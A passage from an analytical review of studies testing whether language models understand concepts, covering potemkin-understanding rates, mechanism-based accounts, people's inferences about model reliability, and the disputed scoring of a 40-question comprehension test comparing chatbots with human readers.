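The researchers then built a more general test that needs no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and works as follows:

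1. The model answers a question about a concept. If it is right, it writes five more questions that test the same concept.
2. It answers each new question. It also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
3. In separate conversations, it grades the answers. A potemkin occurs when it rejects an answer that it meant to be right or accepts one that it meant to be wrong.

In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. Claude rejected this answer when it had to grade it.

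The average potemkin rate in this test was 0.62, which is double the share of cases in which models contradicted themselves (about 31%). The table gives the scores for some of the models, and the figures in both columns are doubled in the same way.

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate in the automated test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
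| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the second figure a lower bound. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when answering or when grading. The test misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so the true rate must be higher.

This argument treats every mistake as a misunderstanding. A model might accept a spoiled answer because it overlooked an arithmetic error, or the change it made might not have spoiled the answer. People who understand a subject also miss errors when they proofread. The figure is a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, which is a weaker claim than a lower bound on misunderstandings.

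The worst models also differ between the two tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves most about their own examples but did comparatively well in the automated test, while Gemini 2.0 did the reverse. The LessWrong post describes as puzzling that reasoning models were more coherent but not clearly better in the automated test. One possible explanation is that some models grade leniently. A model that accepted everything would be wrong about every spoiled answer, and if half the answers were spoiled, its potemkin rate would be 1. Gemini 2.0's rate of 0.86 is close to that.

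DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that potemkins come mainly from incoherence. It was almost always consistent when judging its own examples, yet it got about half of the editing tasks wrong. In the ones it got wrong, it either applied a consistent misconception or had the concept right and failed to apply it.

### Is there anything behind the facade?

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer a different account of the poem. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel and vary in reliability. The mechanism that explains a rhyme scheme may be separate from the one that writes the next line. In people, these abilities usually go together, so we reasonably expect someone who can explain a rule to be able to follow it.

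On this view, GPT-4o's explanation of the rhyme scheme wasn't an illusion. The model also recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so it had the knowledge it needed. The failure shows only that this knowledge didn't control what the model wrote. The relevant mechanism might have been missing from the part that writes poems, inactive, badly applied or outweighed by other mechanisms. The model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

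Queloz and Beckmann give two cases in which researchers looked inside a model and found more ability than its mistakes suggested. In one, a model made errors when balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

The other is a small transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. It usually predicted legal turns, but some of its predictions implied streets that can't exist, and it did much worse when researchers forced detours. In an earlier study, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was far from having learned the true street map. Queloz, Beckmann and a third researcher later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal state. On unfamiliar routes, the model represented the taxi's position on this map too weakly and sometimes confused it with another intersection.

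These cases support Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance, but neither involved the 32 concepts. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o contained a working mechanism for writing ABAB poems. The reply also does not refute the warning about benchmarks. Queloz and Beckmann agree that a model may be able to explain something without being able to do it, and that the ability to do it has to be checked separately.

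### Results since the first study

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 32-concept experiment with 2026 models. Related studies have found similar gaps, though not in every case.

*CORE* (2025) looked at multiple-choice mathematics exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of a conceptual error. When the researchers asked the model to describe the concept involved, it usually gave a correct and complete account. In one example, it stated the rational root theorem accurately after failing to apply it. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers looked only at failures. A teacher who questioned students about exercises they had just failed might also find that many knew the relevant theorem.

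*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studied whether models that can identify people's mental states can also apply that information. A model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know a sealed box is empty, but still predict that she will put it back. On a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the application questions correctly. Across the models tested, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points.

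On a second test, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points. On a third, a Qwen model did better at one kind of application than at the understanding questions. Worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on some of the harder OpenToM questions, from 40.9% to 61.5% for Llama and from 38.0% to 66.5% for Qwen. Examples in a prompt don't change the model itself, so the models already had at least some of the ability they had failed to show.

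*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) tested people as well as models and found that they form concepts differently when they have few examples. It used the number game, in which a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which others fit it too. After one example, people's judgements were already close to those of a statistical model of concept learning, while GPT's were much further away. After four, GPT's were about as close as people's. This is direct evidence that a model and people can interpret the same example differently, though the task involved learning a new concept rather than using a familiar one.

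### What people infer from one right answer

People use something like keystones in everyday life. If a colleague can explain a difficult tax rule, we assume they can also fill in the form. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make this kind of inference about language models. Vafa and Mullainathan later worked on the potemkin study.

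Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that were likely to. A small language model trained on the results predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

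These inferences were often wrong. When people saw Llama 2 70B correctly answer a question about David Hume's theory of morality, they became more confident that it could tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong, but it couldn't. It also solved a problem about soccer players swapping positions but failed another with almost identical wording.

A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are split equally among them, it will be right only two thirds of the time.

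The researchers also compared eight real models, using this score for each answer:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is a person's confidence that it would be right. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. At α = 1, the score suits someone who would rely on a model at least 50% likely to be right, and at α = 99, someone who would require 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible total, so that the result lay between 0 and 1.

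| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 (highest of eight) | 0.379 (lowest) |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 (lowest) | 0.392 (highest) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them too much. The evidence is thin. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. People's estimated confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca, with a difference of only a point or two. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's result. The confidence figures are the small model's predictions of people's judgements on 500 pairs of questions.

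A small additional test on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles compared predictions about models with predictions about people. Participants knew that some answers came from people and others from AI, but not which. Their confidence matched people's performance better than it matched the models'. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan explains that models don't show the patterns of expertise that people do. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

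Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than an AI's. They assumed that the AI's choices would resemble their own about as much as other people's would. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge an AI by how hard a task is for humans. They take failure at a task people find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, and success at a hard one as strong evidence that it is good. Both inferences can be wrong. For example, a model that fails at an easy task may still be useful for many others.

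Experience with AI may weaken this habit. In an experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more mistakes, but whether those mistakes were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, difficulty had an effect mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. The others may already have learned that a model can fail at things people find easy.

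## A comprehension test scored two ways

Whether a model's mistake counts as one that people share depends on how well people do on the same question and on who decides which answers are right. These factors can change a study's conclusion. One group of researchers concluded from 40 short questions that language models don't understand language as people do. Another group reused the questions and concluded that some models do as well as people or better.

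### The original test

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) used questions meant to be so simple that anyone who understood the words would get them right. Each came with a short text about three or five named people, with common verbs and no negation. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest.

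Seven chatbots answered each question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use just one word. The researchers recruited 400 native English speakers, who each answered 20 of the questions three times.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and Bard did worse than guessing. People got about 90%. The models also changed their answers more often than people did when a question was repeated.

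Dentella and colleagues expected critics to say that an average is unfair to the best model, so they compared ChatGPT-4 with the best people. Of the 400 participants, 51 made no mistakes, while ChatGPT-4 made some. But this compares the best of seven models with the best of 400 people, and the other 349 people made mistakes too.

The researchers put people's errors down to the limits of mental processing and to different readings of a word. But they took the models' errors as a sign that models lack a real understanding of language.

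### The same questions, without rereading

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had done well by looking back at the text after reading the question. They gave the 40 questions to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, and half saw the question after the text had disappeared. The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), added newer models. The table shows the main results. For ChatGPT-4 and Falcon, it includes only one-word answers.

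| Who answered | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | Text in view | 90% |
| People in the repeat | Text in view | 85.2% |
| People in the repeat | Text gone before the question | 73.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | One word | 81% |
| Falcon | One word | 76% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 (reasoning models) | Average of three runs | 100% |

Even with the text in view, people in the repeat did worse than people in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues think the original score included two very easy attention checks, one of which asked whether a red door was red. Dentella and colleagues say they left these out, and their total of 24,000 human answers is exactly 400 people times 60 answers, with no room for the checks. Including them would have made little difference anyway. If 5% of the answers were to attention checks and everyone got those right, a score of 85.2% would rise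 to

0.95 × 85.2% + 5% = 85.9%

Something else must explain most of the gap. The original participants saw each question three times, for instance, which may have helped them.

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the condition without rereading because people usually hear or read a sentence only once and go back mainly when they have failed to understand it. But this condition also tests memory. ChatGPT-4, as a left-to-right model, processes the text before it reaches the question, like the people who couldn't reread, but it can still draw on every word when it answers, like the people who could. Its score was between those of the two groups, so whether it did better than people depends on which group is the baseline.

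### One kiss, two scores

One text began "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary" and continued "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary". The question was "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The text describes these kisses:

- Cleo kissed Alice.
- Mary kissed Alice.
- Mary kissed Cleo.

Nobody in the list kisses Mary, so the original answer key has "no". That answer assumes the text mentions every kiss. A reader might also assume that Alice or Cleo kissed Mary back, since people often do, and the words "in this context" seem to invite such an inference.

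Rakshit and colleagues object to marking that inference wrong. They also object to the scoring of a similar question about hugging, where a model lost the point for replying that the text didn't give enough information. Applied to the question about Mary, the two approaches would score these possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Original scoring | Scoring that allows reasonable inferences |
|---|---|---|
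| No. | right | right |
| Yes, someone probably kissed her back. | wrong | right |
| The text doesn't say. | wrong | right |
| Yes, the text says that Alice kissed Mary. | wrong | wrong |

Someone limited to one word can't show which kind of "yes" they mean, and longer answers don't always make this clear. Mixtral, one of the seven chatbots, answered "yes" and explained that Mary had taken part in a lot of kissing. Rakshit and colleagues treat this as a reasonable inference from context. That is generous, because Mixtral never wrote that anyone kissed Mary back, and it may have confused kissing with being kissed.

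Sixteen of the 40 questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often return. Suppose the expected answer was "no" for half of these. A reader who always assumed the action was returned would get eight questions wrong and score 80%, even if they understood every sentence.

People gave the expected answer less often on these questions. For those who could reread the text, the effect was −1.67. If this is a change in log odds, as is usual in such analyses, it multiplies the odds of the expected answer by e^(−1.67), or about 0.19. Someone who got 95% of the other questions right would get about 78% of these right. The effect was smaller, at −1.0, for people who couldn't reread. This suggests many of the "wrong" answers were deliberate, since rereading can correct a lapse of memory but doesn't remove a reason to think Mary was kissed.

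Bard and Gemini, the least accurate of the seven models, also did worse on these questions, with effects of −2.16 and −2.01. This is a failure of the models if they are scored against the answer key, but a shared error, or arguably not an error at all, if they are compared with real people. Bard and Gemini may not have made the same inference as people, though. A model that tends to say "yes" would also do worse on these questions if the expected answer was more often "no". Comparing only questions with the same expected answer would help rule this out.

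### Who checks the checkers?

For the journal version, Rakshit and colleagues also had 350 people judge the 840 longer answers that the models had given in the original study. They changed a score only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This turned 191 wrong answers into right ones and 54 right answers into wrong ones, which would raise the models' average accuracy on these answers by

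(191 − 54) / 840 = 16 percentage points

Some of the original scores were plainly mistakes. For example, when asked whether Andrew was laughed at, Falcon correctly answered that Molly had laughed at him, but the original study marked this answer wrong.

The new scores aren't very reliable either. Four out of five judges were enough to overturn a score, and five people guessing at random would do that 19% of the time. The judges overturned 29% of the scores, upheld 33% and failed to reach 80% agreement on the other 38%. They probably weren't guessing, since anyone who failed the attention checks was excluded, but the low agreement shows that many of these answers are hard to score. The judges may also have made the same inferences about kissing as other people, which would make them better at judging whether an answer is human-like than whether it follows strictly from the text.

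### What Llama 2 preferred and what it wrote

Rakshit and colleagues also checked which answer Llama 2 considered more likely. They measured the probability of each text and question followed by "Yes", and of the same words followed by "No". Both totals include the probability of the text and question, so it cancels out:

p(text, "No") / p(text, "Yes") = p("No" | text) / p("Yes" | text)

Here "text" includes the question. Llama 2 gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on all 40 questions, although it had got only 66% right when it wrote its answers. Guessing would give a perfect result less than once in a trillion attempts. The difference in probability was smaller on the questions about kissing, hugging and greeting.

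A model can give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one and still write the wrong one. In an invented example, the right answer is "No", and the model gives "No" a probability of 5%, "Yes" 3%, and other openings, such as "Based on the text", the remaining 92%. It will usually begin with an explanation, which may end with "yes". Chatbots in the original study often wrote explanations even when told to use one word.

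### Two ways to misjudge a model

Llama 2's results illustrate Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance on a given occasion. A good score can mislead as much as a bad one, since a student who cheats performs well without being competent.

Anthropomorphic bias means crediting a model with human capacities without enough evidence, such as concluding from GPT-5's perfect score that it reads sentences as people do. Anthropocentric bias means holding a model to human standards without good reason. One form is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a capacity because it works differently from ours. Another is auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence when something else may have caused it.

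Millière and Rathkopf describe three such causes in language models. A test may require an unrelated skill, such as stating a judgement about grammar when the question is whether the model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The model may have too little computation before it has to answer. In one experiment, a model first answered that some jars had to be replaced because they were too big, but with more internal steps it correctly chose the glow sticks meant to fit inside them. Finally, one mechanism may interfere with another. Small models trained on a kind of addition can learn a general method but still make mistakes because of answers they memorised earlier.

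Dentella and colleagues allowed for such causes when people made mistakes. They mentioned that some people might read "kiss" as something two people do to each other. If that excuses a person's "yes", it should excuse a model's too, unless there is evidence that the model misread the sentence.

### What a fair comparison needs

A difference in scores is evidence of a difference in ability only if other causes affect people and models about equally, so both need the same instructions and examples. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people matched verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received training and feedback, but the models had no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

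The same argument applies to time and access to the text. A person who can reread and think for a minute should be compared with a model that can write out its reasoning, while a model that must answer at once is better compared with a person in a hurry. Rakshit and colleagues partly follow this argument by comparing reasoning models with people who could reread.

A comparison between models and people can be unfair even when both take the test under identical conditions. In letter puzzles, a solver might see ABC change to ABE and have to change MNO the same way, to MNQ. Models did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet, and some took this as a sign that models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the new version requires counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which models do badly without tools. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet and move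 along it step by step. Testing the counting separately would show how much of the difference it explains.

Answers from people and models also need to be scored the same way, preferably by judges who don't know which are which. The baseline has to come from real people, because researchers can be wrong about what people will say. Dentella and colleagues introduced their study with sentences that models had misjudged, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which breaks a rule of grammar. Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate seven of these sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical), and this one averaged 4.85. People disagreed with the linguists' verdict on five of the seven sentences if the cutoff for counting a sentence as grammatical is 4, or on six if it is 3.5, the cutoff used in the journal version.

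In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. They gave a sample of the questions to 117 people, whose answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, people matched 45% of the official answers, slightly worse than guessing. A model that answered as most people do could therefore fail such a test, while one that scored 100% would outperform people by the test's standard without answering as they do. Ying and colleagues chose subjective benchmarks, so the disagreement would probably be smaller in a subject like arithmetic.

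### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Three of the original authors had already answered similar criticism in a dispute about grammar. In their earlier study, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), models were asked whether sentences were grammatical and did barely better than chance. Critics instead found that models nearly always assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

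Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged single sentences while the models compared pairs. The best surprisal cut-off they found for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 58% to 60% of them correctly. They also faulted the critics' scoring, which had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because "C" was the code for a correct sentence.

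The cut-off is a harsh test because length and rare words raise a sentence's surprisal even when it is grammatical. Suppose a long sentence has a surprisal of 80 bits and its ungrammatical version has 86, while a short sentence has 30 and its ungrammatical version has 36. The model assigns lower surprisal to the grammatical sentence in both pairs, yet no single cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly. The objection is also weaker against the analysis of Llama 2, which compared two answers to the same question, much as people had to choose between "yes" and "no".

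A more basic objection does apply to Llama 2. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) argues that a probability is a number researchers interpret, not an answer the model produces. This is a good reason not to count the 100% as Llama 2's performance, but a weaker reason to ignore it as evidence of competence, since the model must have used information about who did what to give the expected answer the higher probability every time.

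The same paper argues that a higher score doesn't make a model human-like. ChatGPT-4 answered 80% of a set of grammar questions correctly and people answered 76% correctly, but it outscored them only on grammatical sentences. It also changed its answer between repetitions 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people.

Rakshit and colleagues consider such comparisons of stability uninformative, partly because a model's stability depends on how it picks its words. A model that gives "no" a probability of 80% and samples its answers will give the same answer three times in a row 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). With the same probabilities, a model that always picks the most probable word will give the same answer every time. People may also have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

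We also don't know whether people and models answer "yes" to the question about Mary for the same reason. In the original study, people answered in one word even when they could write more, so there are no human explanations to compare with Mixtral's. Researchers could ask people to explain their answers and have the same judges score both sets of explanations. This would show how often people and Mixtral assumed that someone had kissed Mary back, and how often they misread who kissed whom.
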